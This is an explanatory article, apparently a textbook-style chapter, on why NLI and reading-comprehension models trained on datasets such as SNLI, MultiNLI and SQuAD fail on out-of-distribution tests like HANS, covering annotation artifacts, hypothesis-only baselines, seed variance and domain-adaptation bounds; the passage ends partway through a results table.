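# Out-of-distribution failures in textual entailment and reading comprehension

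## The two tasks and how their datasets are made

Textual entailment and reading comprehension are two standard tasks in natural language processing. In textual entailment, also called natural language inference (NLI), a program reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). In reading comprehension, the program reads a passage and a question and answers from the passage, usually by selecting a span of consecutive words. Researchers train models for both tasks on large datasets and test them on held-out items from the same dataset. Scores on these in-distribution tests can be very high. *A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports that the best models had already passed the human score on several reading datasets. But models with high scores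 often do much worse on out-of-distribution (OOD) tests, whose items were written for the same task by other people or under other instructions.

In one entailment item, the premise is "A soccer game with multiple males playing". The hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport" follows from it, so the label is entailment. "The field is empty" would contradict the premise, and "The home side is winning" would be neutral because the premise doesn't give the score. The first pair comes from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues presented in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015).

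For reading comprehension, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues' 2016 paper on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*) opens with the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" The passage describes precipitation as water that "falls under gravity". A reader who sees that "under" here marks a cause rather than a place answers "gravity".

Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) argue in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* that to choose one of three labels for a sentence pair, the only difficult thing a system needs is a good representation of what the sentences mean. This makes entailment a clean test of meaning, provided that a system can't work out the labels in some other way, and this condition turns out to be very important.

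### Scoring an answer

Accuracy, the share of pairs labeled correctly, is enough to score entailment. SNLI's three labels are almost equally common, so a program that always outputs the most frequent one scores 34.3% on the test set.

Spans need more care, because two people can mark different words and mean the same thing. Rajpurkar and colleagues mention "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". Suppose the shorter phrase is the reference answer and a model outputs the longer one. Exact match (EM), the share of answers identical to a reference, gives the model nothing. Token F1 gives credit for shared words. Once the scorer drops the article, the prediction has four words and the reference two, and both reference words appear in the prediction. Precision, the share of predicted words that occur in the reference, is 2/4. Recall, the share of reference words that occur in the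 prediction, is 2/2. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67

If a question has several reference answers, the scorer keeps the best match, and the dataset's F1 is the average over all questions.

An F1 of 0.67 seems reasonable for an answer that is more or less right, but a wrong answer can get the same score. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, the reference is "a cat in the garden" and the prediction is "a dog in the garden". Ignoring articles, two words out of three match in both directions, so F1 is again 0.67. EM penalises small differences in wording, while F1 can give a wrong answer substantial credit, so a fall in only one of them can mislead. Human answers also score below 100%. Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one worker's answers against the other workers' and got 77.0% EM and 86.8% F1, with most of the loss coming from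 disagreements like the monsoon example.

### One caption, one paragraph

To build SNLI, Bowman and colleagues took photo captions from Flickr30k, which has about 160,000 captions for some 30,000 images, and showed them to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online jobs. Workers saw only the caption, not the photo, and had to write three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". Each new caption became a hypothesis, labeled according to the box the worker had typed it in.

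About 2,500 workers each wrote sentences to fit labels they were given, rather than labeling existing pairs. They wrote roughly 230 sentences each on average, for a total of 570,152 pairs. The hypotheses are typically around seven words long. Bowman and colleagues caught a few workers reusing one sentence for many captions, which their guidance forbade. Subtler habits are harder to forbid, and a habit associated with one label creates an annotation artifact, a feature that predicts the label only because of how the dataset was made.

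About a tenth of the pairs, including all of the development and test sets, were then checked. Four more workers labeled each of these pairs, and a label became the gold label if it got at least three of the five votes, counting the author's. For the premise "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" and the hypothesis "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella", three votes went to neutral, one to entailment and one to contradiction, so the gold label is neutral. All five votes matched on 58% of the checked pairs, and the majority overruled the author on 6.8%. Most of the training pairs were never checked, and a similar share of their labels would presumably be overruled.

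To build SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues sampled 536 of the 10,000 Wikipedia articles that rank highest by the links pointing to them. They split the sampled articles into paragraphs and discarded the short ones. Workers had about four minutes per paragraph to write up to five questions and highlight the shortest stretch of text that answered each one. Other workers then answered the development and test questions to provide additional reference answers. SQuAD has 107,785 questions in total.

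The paragraph stayed in view while the worker wrote. The instructions urged workers to use their own words, and the page disabled copy and paste, but the questions still share wording with the source text. In the precipitation passage, droplets merge "via collision with other rain drops or ice crystals within a cloud". One worker asked, "Where do water droplets collide with ice crystals to form precipitation?" A program can answer this correctly by finding the sentence that shares the most words with the question and picking out a phrase that gives a location. Rajpurkar and colleagues built a simple classifier that worked in a similar way, using features that included weighted counts of shared words. It found the right sentence 79.3% of the time, but its F1 was only 51.0% because choosing the exact span within the sentence was harder.

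### Other ways to make the same kind of item

The older entailment sets came from the PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment (RTE) challenges, a series of contests whose first round Dagan, Glickman and Magnini described in *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* (2006). To make the examples in the second round more realistic, Bar-Haim, Dagan and colleagues based most of them on the output of actual language systems (*The second pascal recognising textual entailment challenge*). The traditional RTE task had two labels, but the fifth round also offered a three-way version, introduced in the fourth (Bentivogli, Dagan and colleagues, *The Fifth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, 2009). Bowman and colleagues report that these sets held fewer than a thousand examples each, too few to train a neural network of any size.

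MultiNLI, the corpus of Williams and colleagues, follows almost the same procedure as SNLI but replaces the captions with premises from ten genres, including telephone conversations, travel guides, fiction and the 9/11 Commission's report. The premises average 22.3 words, compared with 14.1 in SNLI. For each premise, workers again wrote one sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be and one that was definitely incorrect. The wording of their instructions varied slightly by genre. The corpus has 433,000 pairs, but its training set covers only five genres. The "matched" test set uses the same five, and the "mismatched" test set uses the other five.

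Williams and colleagues trained ESIM, a neural network roughly level with the best on SNLI at the time. It scored 72.3% on the matched test and 72.1% on the mismatched one, so its accuracy barely dropped on new genres. Perhaps what workers do with a premise matters more than where the premise came from, though one corpus can't establish that.

In trivia datasets, unlike in SQuAD, the questions are written before the text is collected. For *SearchQA*, Dunn, Sagun and colleagues (2017) took question-answer pairs from an archive of the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, searched Google for each question and kept the returned snippets, about 50 per question. *Ask the Right Questions* (2017) reproduces one clue, "This 'Father of Our Country' didn't really chop down a cherry tree", whose answer is George Washington. The clue's author had never seen the snippets and was trying to be oblique. Dunn and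 colleagues then removed snippets that contained the exact question or words such as "trivia", dropped questions whose answer appeared in no snippet, and kept only answers of three words or fewer.

In *TriviaQA*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) did much the same with 95,000 questions from trivia websites, which they paired with whole web pages and Wikipedia articles. They assumed that a document containing the answer string answers the question. A manual check found enough evidence for 79.7% of questions in the Wikipedia part and 75.4% in the web part, so for at least a fifth of the questions, the span marked as correct may be in text that doesn't support it.

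Questions written without sight of the text, as in TriviaQA, seem to draw on more than one sentence more often. Joshi and colleagues found that 40% of a sample of their Wikipedia items did so, where Rajpurkar and colleagues had counted 13.6% in SQuAD. The differences in wording were smaller. Synonyms separated the question from the answer sentence in 41% of the TriviaQA sample and 33.3% of the SQuAD sample, and sentence structure differed in 69% and 64.1%. Each team judged its own small sample, so these comparisons are rough. Still, BiDAF, a strong neural model of the period, scored 68% on SQuAD and 40% on TriviaQA when it was trained on each. The datasets differ even though both draw on Wikipedia, the most common source of passages among the 60 datasets that Dzendzik, Vogel and Foster surveyed in *English Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (2021).

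### A dataset as a sample

A dataset's source texts, instructions to writers, labelling rules and filters together form its data-generating process. For convenience, we treat this process as a probability distribution p(x, y), where x is what the model reads (premise and hypothesis, or passage and question) and y is the correct output. The dataset is a sample from this distribution. Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020) also hold, in *Beyond Leaderboards*, that the design of the data collection determines the distribution.

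Splitting the dataset at random into a training part and a test part gives two samples from the same p. The test score estimates how often the model would be right on fresh items from p. It's a good estimate, since with 10,000 test pairs and an accuracy near 87%, the standard error is about a third of a percentage point. But it applies only to p. Any regularity that connects x to y in the training part also connects them in the test part, whether it comes from the meaning of the sentences or from a habit of the people who wrote them. A model that has learned such a habit therefore doesn't lose accuracy on the test part.

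Bowman and colleagues put each caption in only one split, and Rajpurkar and colleagues did the same with each article, so a model can't gain from memorising a particular text. The training and test examples still come from the same pool of workers, following the same instructions. Dunn and colleagues went a little further and took their validation and test questions from later years than the training questions, so the topics can change while the rest of the process stays the same.

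A dataset made in another way can depart from p in several respects, and a lower score means something different in each case.

The inputs can change while the correct output for any given input stays the same, meaning that p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. MultiNLI's mismatched genres come close to this. A model that has learned the task should still perform well on them, so a drop in performance suggests a weakness in the model, or at least a gap in its training data, such as the absence of fundraising letters.

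Label frequencies, p(y), can change while the kinds of items within each label stay the same. Suppose a model is right on 90% of entailment pairs and 60% of all others. If SNLI's neutral and contradiction labels are merged into one, as Bowman and colleagues did for some of their comparisons, a third of the pairs are entailments and the model scores 70%. The same model scores 75% on a test where half the pairs are entailments.

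The labelling rule can also change, so that the same x gets a different y. Bowman and colleagues discuss a pair of sentences, one reporting that a boat sank in the Pacific and the other that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences must describe the same event, as SNLI's photo instructions imply, and neutral if they need not. No model can satisfy both rules unless something in its input shows which one applies. The change can be subtler in reading comprehension. SearchQA has no answers longer than three words, so a model that learns to keep its spans that short will lose exact matches wherever the reference answers are longer. Such a drop in score mostly reflects the difference between the two datasets.

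A new dataset usually changes all of these at once, so some researchers build challenge sets, which are OOD tests that try to isolate one ability or suspected weakness.

### Three generations of model

The models in this research fall into three generations. The earliest represent each word as a vector of numbers, called an embedding. Most then read the text with a recurrent network such as an LSTM, which processes the words in order and carries a running state, and use attention, which weighs each word of one text against the words of the other. ESIM, from *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference* (2016), does this for entailment. BiDAF does it for reading comprehension and outputs the start and end of a span. Such models learn the task from a single dataset, and they became practical for entailment only once SNLI was available to train them. Fine-tuned encoders followed in 2018 with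 BERT. *Predicting Human Psychometric Properties Using Computational Language Models* (2022) describes BERT as a transformer, a network that relies on attention and has no recurrent links. BERT first learns to predict missing words in a large body of text (pretraining) and then trains further on labelled examples of one task (fine-tuning). The most recent generation, prompted language models, get an instruction and perhaps a few examples in their input, with no further training on the task. SNLI and MultiNLI remain in use for large language models, and *Lost in Inference* (2024) takes its items from their development sets. "Out-of-distribution" is hard to define for a prompted model because there is no single training dataset for the test to differ from, and the pretraining text may include the test.

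### What a lower score can mean

The ESIM that Williams and colleagues trained on MultiNLI scored 72.3% on MultiNLI's matched test set and 60.7% on SNLI's. The same architecture scores 86.7% on SNLI after training on SNLI, so SNLI is not the harder dataset. The instructions to workers and the three labels were nearly the same for both datasets. MultiNLI also covers ten genres, yet the model trained on almost 400,000 of its pairs scored 26 points lower on SNLI than the model trained on SNLI's image captions.

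A model's score can fall on a test made differently because of what the model learned, what the test changed, or both. The MultiNLI model may have lacked practice with short descriptions of scenes. The SNLI model may also have owed part of its 86.7% to habits of SNLI's writers that MultiNLI's writers didn't share, in which case the higher score is the misleading one. Accuracy on the two test sets isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

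## How models learn cues that hold in only one dataset

Researchers can check directly for the habits of a dataset's writers by looking for them in the sentences, then measuring how well a program performs with little other information.

### From instructions to cue words

An SNLI worker who had to write a definitely false caption had an easy way out. The photos mostly show people doing things, so a sentence that puts those people to sleep is false of almost any of them, and so is a sentence with nobody in it. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, measured how closely each hypothesis word goes with each label:

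p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

"Sleeping" occurred 108 times in their count, with a score of 0.88 for contradiction. "Asleep" scored 0.91, and "Nobody", with 52 occurrences, scored 1.00.

To write a caption that might be true, workers had to add some detail that the photo left open. They often added a reason, a purpose or an adjective, so words like "because" and "tall" suggest the neutral label. For a true caption, they tended to drop detail, changing a dog to an animal or a guitar to an instrument. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) illustrates these habits with a single premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks who talks to two men on a loading dock. The true caption mentions "at least three people", the neutral one says she sells the sticks "to help provide for her family", and the false one says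 she is "not taking money" for them.

The instructions may have encouraged this, since their example about two dogs included "animals outdoors" and a purpose clause, "to catch a stick". Both "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words that Gururangan and colleagues found most typical of entailment in SNLI. They think the example primed the workers. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by collecting a second batch with a different example.

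Sentence length is also a cue. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine tokens, while 60% of the entailment hypotheses have seven or fewer, presumably because annotators wrote neutral hypotheses by adding details to the caption and entailment hypotheses by removing them.

Only some of these cues carry over to MultiNLI. In both datasets, negation is associated with contradiction and "because" with neutral. But "outdoors" is a cue for entailment in SNLI, whose premises describe personal photos, while MultiNLI's most typical entailment words are vaguer, such as "some" and "something".

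Gururangan and colleagues call these cues *annotation artifacts*, and *HypoNLI* (2020) lists "statistical irregularities" and "partial-input heuristics" as other names. None of these names implies that the items are wrong. "There is an animal" does follow from a sentence about a dog. The problem is that SNLI has too few hypotheses that contain "animal" and aren't labeled entailment.

### What the training loss rewards

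A neural classifier outputs a probability for each label, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the average loss over the N training pairs:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a premise-hypothesis pair and yᵢ is its correct label. Before training, a classifier might assign each label a probability of 1/3, which gives a loss of log 3 ≈ 1.10 per pair.

Suppose it then learns a single fact, that "sleeping" in the hypothesis means contradiction with probability 0.88, and splits the remaining 0.12 evenly between the other labels. Its average loss on the pairs with "sleeping" becomes

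−0.88 log 0.88 − 0.12 log 0.06 ≈ 0.45

The classifier has removed well over half of the loss on these pairs without using the premise. Comparing the two sentences properly could remove the rest, but three quarters of the remaining loss comes from the 12% of pairs where the cue is wrong, so the training signal for learning the comparison comes mostly from those few pairs. The comparison is also much more complicated to learn than a weight on one word.

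The formula does not account for why a prediction is right, so a cue lowers L whether it comes from the meaning of the sentences or from workers writing in a hurry. The same weight would push a model towards the wrong label on a dataset whose writers described sleeping children accurately.

### Reading only the hypothesis

Training a classifier on hypotheses and labels, without the premises, measures how much such cues help in total. Gururangan and colleagues did this with fastText, an off-the-shelf program that represents a sentence as a collection of words and two-word sequences. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly, nearly twice the score for always giving the most frequent label. On MultiNLI's matched and mismatched sets, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most frequent label.

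Poliak and colleagues did the same with a recurrent network on ten datasets, which they grouped by how the hypotheses were produced. The table shows test accuracy, except for MultiNLI, where it shows accuracy on the matched development set because the test labels weren't public.

| Dataset | Source of hypotheses and labels | Labeled pairs | Hypothesis only | Most frequent label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
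| SNLI | Workers wrote a hypothesis for each label | 550,000 | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | Same | 425,000 | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| JOCI | Programs made the pairs, people labeled them | 30,000 | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| SciTail | Same | 25,000 | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| SICK | Same | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | Same | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| Add-one RTE | Same | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SPR | Programs converted data from another task | 150,000 | 86.6% | 65.4% |
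| FN+ | Same | 150,000 | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| DPR | Same | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The gains are largest where workers wrote sentences to fit a label, but the table is weaker evidence about construction methods than it looks. The network gave every item the same label on the four smallest datasets, where it may have had too few examples to learn from. One of the four is SICK, and Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work in which negation and word overlap predicted its labels well. The failure of a hypothesis-only classifier therefore doesn't prove that a dataset has no cues.

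A high score from a network that sees only the hypothesis doesn't always come from an artifact of the dataset. SPR's items ask whether a participant in an event had some property, such as being sentient. The network could guess that "Experts were sentient" is true and "The campaign was sentient" is false, and it beat the best published system, which had access to the premises. It relied partly on knowledge about experts and campaigns that would be just as useful on another dataset. FN+ is a clearer case of an artifact. Its sentences were produced by automatic word substitution, and many are ungrammatical. Of 50 hypotheses that the network correctly marked as not following from the premise, 20% were grammatical, compared with 88% of 50 that it correctly marked as following. Bad grammar is a sign of a failed substitution in FN+, but there's no reason to expect it to predict the label in other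 datasets.

For SNLI, at least, the cue words leave little doubt that most of the signal comes from the writing process. About two thirds of its test labels can be predicted without the premise, but a model that sees both sentences may not get its answers this way. To investigate, Gururangan and colleagues split the test items into Easy ones, which fastText had labeled correctly, and Hard ones, which it had not. ESIM, the recurrent network from the previous section, scored 92.6% on the Easy part of SNLI and 71.3% on the Hard part. On MultiNLI's matched set, it scored 86.2% and 59.3%.

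They conclude that such models "rely heavily" on artifacts. The gap fits that reading, but ESIM also scores a respectable 71.3% on items where fastText, by construction, scores zero, so it must be using the premise for many of them. The Hard part probably also has more than its share of doubtful labels, because a wrong label is less likely to match the cue words, and this would widen the gap even for a model that didn't use those words. Some reliance on artifacts seems very likely, but the split doesn't measure how much.

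Replacing the workers with a language model doesn't get rid of the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers did well on model-written data too. Other work changes the training instead of the data. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes a debiasing method that gives less weight to pairs that a hypothesis-only model already gets right.

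### Reading only the question or only the passage

Reading comprehension also has two inputs, and Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, removed each in turn. To remove the question, they gave each passage a random question from the dataset but kept its original answer. To remove the passage, they replaced it with random words and, where a model had to choose its answer from the text, scattered the candidate answers among them. They did not change the models' architectures, so any loss in accuracy came from the missing information.

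The results varied widely between datasets. bAbI is a collection of 20 synthetic tasks with a vocabulary of about 150 words, and on four of them a model with no usable question scored above 80%. In the Children's Book Test, the passage is 20 consecutive sentences from a story and the question is the next sentence with a word missing. When the missing word was a verb, a memory network scored 55.7% from the question alone and 52.5% with the story. A stronger model did benefit from the story on other word types. On names, it scored 74.9% with the story and 50.6% without it. Who-did-What asks for a person's name missing from a news sentence, with 3.5 candidates on average, so random guessing should score a little under 30%. A model with a news article but no usable question scored 52.2%, compared with 67.0% for a model given both. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that the model without a usable question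 had memorised facts about particular people.

SQuAD was far harder to answer from the question or the passage alone. QANet, one of the best models on it at the time, had an F1 of 79.1% with both inputs, 14.8% with only the passage and 4.0% with only the question. Kaushik and Lipton call the dataset unusually carefully designed.

That praise applies only to cues found in the question alone or the passage alone. SQuAD's questions share words with the sentences that answer them, and a model needs both the question and the passage to use this cue. Neither corrupted version can reveal it, so a dataset full of such cues could pass both tests.

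### Word overlap and HANS

Entailment has a similar cue. If a worker writes a true sentence by deleting part of the premise, every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. In SNLI, this complete overlap occurs in 8.8% of the entailment hypotheses and 0.2% of the rest. Because the three labels are about equally common, a program that answers "entailment" for every pair with complete overlap would be right about 96% of the time.

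McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted such pairs in MultiNLI's training set. The label was entailment for 2,158 of them and something else for 261, so the rule "overlap means entailment" is right for

2,158 / (2,158 + 261) = 89.2%

The 261 exceptions are less than 0.07% of the 392,702 training pairs, so a model that got them all wrong would lose almost no training accuracy. They also aren't all strong evidence against the overlap rule. In 133 of them, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle those with a second rule, that a missing negation means contradiction, and keep the overlap rule for everything else. The overlap rule is then right for 94.4% of the remaining pairs it applies to.

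McCoy and colleagues built a challenge set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), on which the overlap rule works only half the time. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because contradiction and neutral were often hard to tell apart in its sentences. A program that follows the rule always answers "entailment", so it scores 100% on the entailment half and 0% on the other. The correct answer for any given pair of sentences is the same in MultiNLI and HANS, but the proportion of pairs that fit the rule is different.

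HANS tests the overlap rule and two narrower versions of it. In the subsequence version, the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise. In the constituent version, that run is also a complete grammatical unit, such as a clause. McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates for each rule, five where it gives the right answer and five where it doesn't, and generated 1,000 examples from each template, for a total of 30,000. They made sure that examples for a broader rule didn't also fit a narrower one, so no overlap example is also a subsequence example.

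They also tried to rule out other explanations for a low score. They started from a vocabulary in which every noun is a plausible subject or object for the verbs, so a model can't reject a hypothesis just because it describes something absurd. They used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MultiNLI in each grammatical pattern the test requires.

The table shows how many MultiNLI training pairs support or contradict each rule, and the HANS accuracy of a BERT model fine-tuned on MultiNLI. The counts for a broader rule include those for the narrower ones.

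| Rule | A pair on which it fails | MultiNLI pairs for / against | BERT where the rule is right | BERT where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | "The doctors visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctors" | 2,158 / 261 | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | "The senator near the lawyer danced" / "The lawyer danced" | 1,274 / 72 | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" / "The actor slept" | 1,004 / 58 | 98% | 16% |

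The same BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test. It averaged 16% on the overlap items, but its accuracy varied widely among them. It was right on 39% of pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but on 0% of those that only swap subject and object. ESIM did worse, scoring 1% or 2% in each of the categories where the rule fails.

To check whether the HANS sentences are just too odd, McCoy and colleagues gave a sample to three linguists, who averaged 97%, and to 95 workers on Mechanical Turk, who averaged 76%. The 76% is a figure for careful readers, because it excludes another 105 workers who missed at least one control question. The workers found HANS harder than MultiNLI, but they were about as accurate on non-entailment (77%) as on entailment (75%), so their mistakes don't seem to come from the overlap rule.

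BERT can probably represent the difference between a subject and an object, since it handles subject-verb agreement in other tests. McCoy and colleagues therefore attribute its failure on HANS mostly to MultiNLI, which rarely requires a model to apply that knowledge to inference. When they added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training set, the same architecture scored close to 100% on HANS. Later models also score higher on HANS without such examples, for reasons that are less clear.

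### One hundred copies of BERT

All of those BERT figures come from one training run. In fine-tuning, a random seed determines the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training examples. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only these two things.

The 100 copies performed very similarly on MultiNLI's development set, with accuracies from 83.6% to 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. All 100 copies were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs, and all were wrong on 526.

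On the 5,000 HANS overlap items where the rule fails, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28%. On the subject-object swaps alone it ranged from 0% to 66%. With 5,000 overlap items, the choice of items would move a score by less than a point, so the spread is a real difference between the copies. The small differences on MultiNLI may instead come from the choice of test items. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tunings of the same size of BERT on MRPC, a dataset of paraphrases. Test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but an estimated 0.21 points with an unlimited supply of test items. Most of the apparent difference between seeds therefore came from the particular test set.

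The 16% scored by the single BERT in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* was thus not unusual, and with another seed the paper might have reported 50%. Its finding for the other rules is more robust. Among the 100 copies, the highest score was 14% where the subsequence rule fails and 24% where the constituent rule fails.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this situation underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. The training data are compatible with several rules that do about equally well on held-out items, and which one a model learns depends on chance. For example, one model might follow the overlap rule, while another differs only in getting the exceptions right. If the exceptions are as rare in the development set as in the training set, the two models would differ on six or seven of its 9,815 pairs. The typical sampling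 error for accuracy on a set of this size is about 36 pairs, so their MultiNLI scores couldn't show which model is better. On HANS, however, the first model would get half of the items wrong and the second would get them all right.

McCoy and colleagues explain the spread by the shape of the loss. Training adjusts the weights until the loss stops falling, and there appear to be many such stopping points with about equally low loss. The starting weights and the order of examples determine which one a run reaches. Later evidence fits this explanation. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues got almost the same two groups whether they divided the 100 copies by their score on these overlap items or by the basin of the loss in which they lie.

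HANS shows both underspecification and a misleading cue, which are different problems. All 100 copies of BERT fail on the subsequence items, so MultiNLI pushes BERT towards the wrong rule fairly reliably. On the overlap items, the training data doesn't determine the outcome, possibly because MultiNLI supports the overlap rule less strongly. Subtracting the subsequence pairs from the counts in the table leaves 884 pairs that support the overlap rule and 189 that contradict it, so 82% support it, compared with 95% for the subsequence rule. These percentages don't prove that the level of support affects the outcome, and McCoy and colleagues didn't test whether it does.

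All 100 copies also started from the same pretrained BERT. McCoy and colleagues expect that the copies would vary even more if each were pretrained separately.

### A bound on error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a limit on how badly a classifier can do on a new distribution. They consider tasks with two labels and a fixed set H of possible classifiers, for example all those that one architecture can express. S is the source, the distribution of the training data, and T is the target. For every classifier h in H,

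ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_T(h) is the error of h on the target, and ε_S(h) is its error on the source, which an ordinary in-distribution test estimates.

The divergence d(S, T) depends on how often classifiers in H disagree with each other. For any two classifiers, the gap is the difference between how often they give different labels on the source S and how often they do so on the target T. The divergence is twice the largest gap across all pairs in H. Computing it requires only inputs, not correct labels. If S and T are the same distribution, the gap is zero for every pair.

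The last term, λ, is the best joint error, which is the smallest sum of source and target error that any classifier in H achieves. It's large when no single classifier in H does well on both source and target, as happens when the two datasets have different rules for labeling the same sentences.

The proof combines three inequalities. h can be wrong on the target only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree, so ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on the target. That rate is at most their rate of disagreement on the source plus ½ d(S, T), by the definition of the divergence. They can disagree on the source only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound, where λ = ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*).

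The bound is little use for predicting a particular model's target error, as the 100 BERTs illustrate. Here the source is MultiNLI with neutral and contradiction merged, and the target is the HANS overlap items where the rule fails. Each copy has a source error of at most 0.164. The divergence and λ are the same for every copy because they depend on H and the two distributions, not on h. The bound is therefore almost the same for all of them. It has to hold for the worst copy, which is wrong on 95% of the target items, so it can't be much below 0.95 for the best copy, which is wrong on 45%.

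These figures also show that the divergence term is responsible. BERT trained on MultiNLI plus HANS-like examples had an error of 15.6% on MultiNLI and close to zero on HANS, so λ is at most about 0.16. For the sum to reach 0.95, half the divergence must be at least 0.63. MultiNLI and HANS are far apart in the sense that classifiers that agree on one can disagree on most of the other.

The bound is also hard to use in practice. Computing λ requires labeled target data, and Ben-David and colleagues remark that with enough of it, one wouldn't need to transfer a classifier. Finding the pair of classifiers with the largest gap is generally intractable. Estimating the divergence from m unlabeled items per distribution adds a term that grows with the capacity of H and shrinks only as m grows. For a network with as many weights as BERT, this term is much larger than all the others.

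In their experiments, Ben-David and colleagues used simple linear classifiers to sort Amazon reviews into positive and negative, and assumed that λ was negligible. In place of the divergence, they measured how well a classifier could tell which product category a review came from. With clothing reviews as the target, the more distant categories gave higher errors, so the measure was useful for comparing sources. However, its size was not informative, because for books and DVDs the distance alone was well over 0.5, the error expected from tossing a coin. They say that their plotted bounds aren't meant as numerical proxies for the true error.

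Test data can look clearly different from training data with little or no loss of accuracy. A classifier could surely distinguish many of MultiNLI's genres by their vocabulary, yet ESIM's accuracy was only 0.2 points lower on genres missing from its training data. HANS uses plain sentences about doctors and lawyers, with verbs that appear in MultiNLI's training set, but a BERT model that scores 84% on MultiNLI can get every subject-object swap wrong.

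## Entailment tests that replace a single word

The HANS pairs that BERT gets wrong reuse the words of the premise but differ in meaning because of sentence structure. For *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) instead built a test by keeping the sentence and changing one word. For example, "The man is holding a saxophone" becomes "The man is holding an electric guitar", and a model has to know that these are different instruments.

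### Making the pairs

The premises come from SNLI's training set, so any model trained on SNLI has already seen them. Glockner and colleagues collected replacement words from websites for learners of English and sorted them into 14 categories, such as colors, drinks, countries and ordinal numbers. They created each hypothesis by replacing one of these words in a premise with another. A synonym or a hypernym (a more general term, as "instrument" is for "saxophone") should produce an entailment, while an antonym or a term that excludes the original one should produce a contradiction. They got a few neutral pairs without aiming for them. For example, if "wine" becomes "champagne", the premise neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis.

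The contradicting words were meant to be close in topic and to fit the same sentences, so nationalities and countries were limited to pairs with geographic or cultural ties, such as Japan and China or Argentina and Spain.

A model could also fail because it has never seen the new word, which would be less interesting. To prevent this, Glockner and colleagues used only words that occur in SNLI's training set and have a pretrained embedding. The median replacement word occurs in about 150 training examples, while "Portugal" occurs in one and "man" in 248,051.

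Automatic replacement can produce nonsense. In a sentence about Michael Jordan, replacing "Jordan" with "Syria" gives "Michael Syria". One filter for such errors counted two-word sequences in Wikipedia and dropped any sentence where the new word formed a sequence that occurred fewer than 10 times.

Three crowd workers then judged each remaining pair by answering three yes/no questions: whether the two sentences describe the same event, whether the hypothesis adds information, and whether the hypothesis is incorrect or ungrammatical. A pair was discarded if any worker answered "yes" to the last question. Otherwise, a worker's answers meant contradiction if the events differed, neutral if the event was the same and the hypothesis added information, and entailment if the event was the same and it added none. Each pair received the majority label.

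This left 8,193 pairs. Glockner and colleagues estimate human accuracy on them at 94.1%, compared with 87.7% on SNLI's test set, so people find the new pairs easier.

### Results

They tested three neural models whose only outside knowledge of words came from pretrained embeddings. Decomposable Attention matches each premise word with similar hypothesis words and compares them pair by pair. ESIM combines similar matching with a recurrent network. The Residual-Stacked-Encoder turns each sentence into a single vector separately. The table shows accuracy after training on SNLI alone, and accuracy on the new test after adding a second training set.

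| Model | SNLI test | New test | New test, MultiNLI added | New test, SciTail added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7% | 51.9% | 65.8% | 49.0% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 65.6% | 74.9% | 67.7% |
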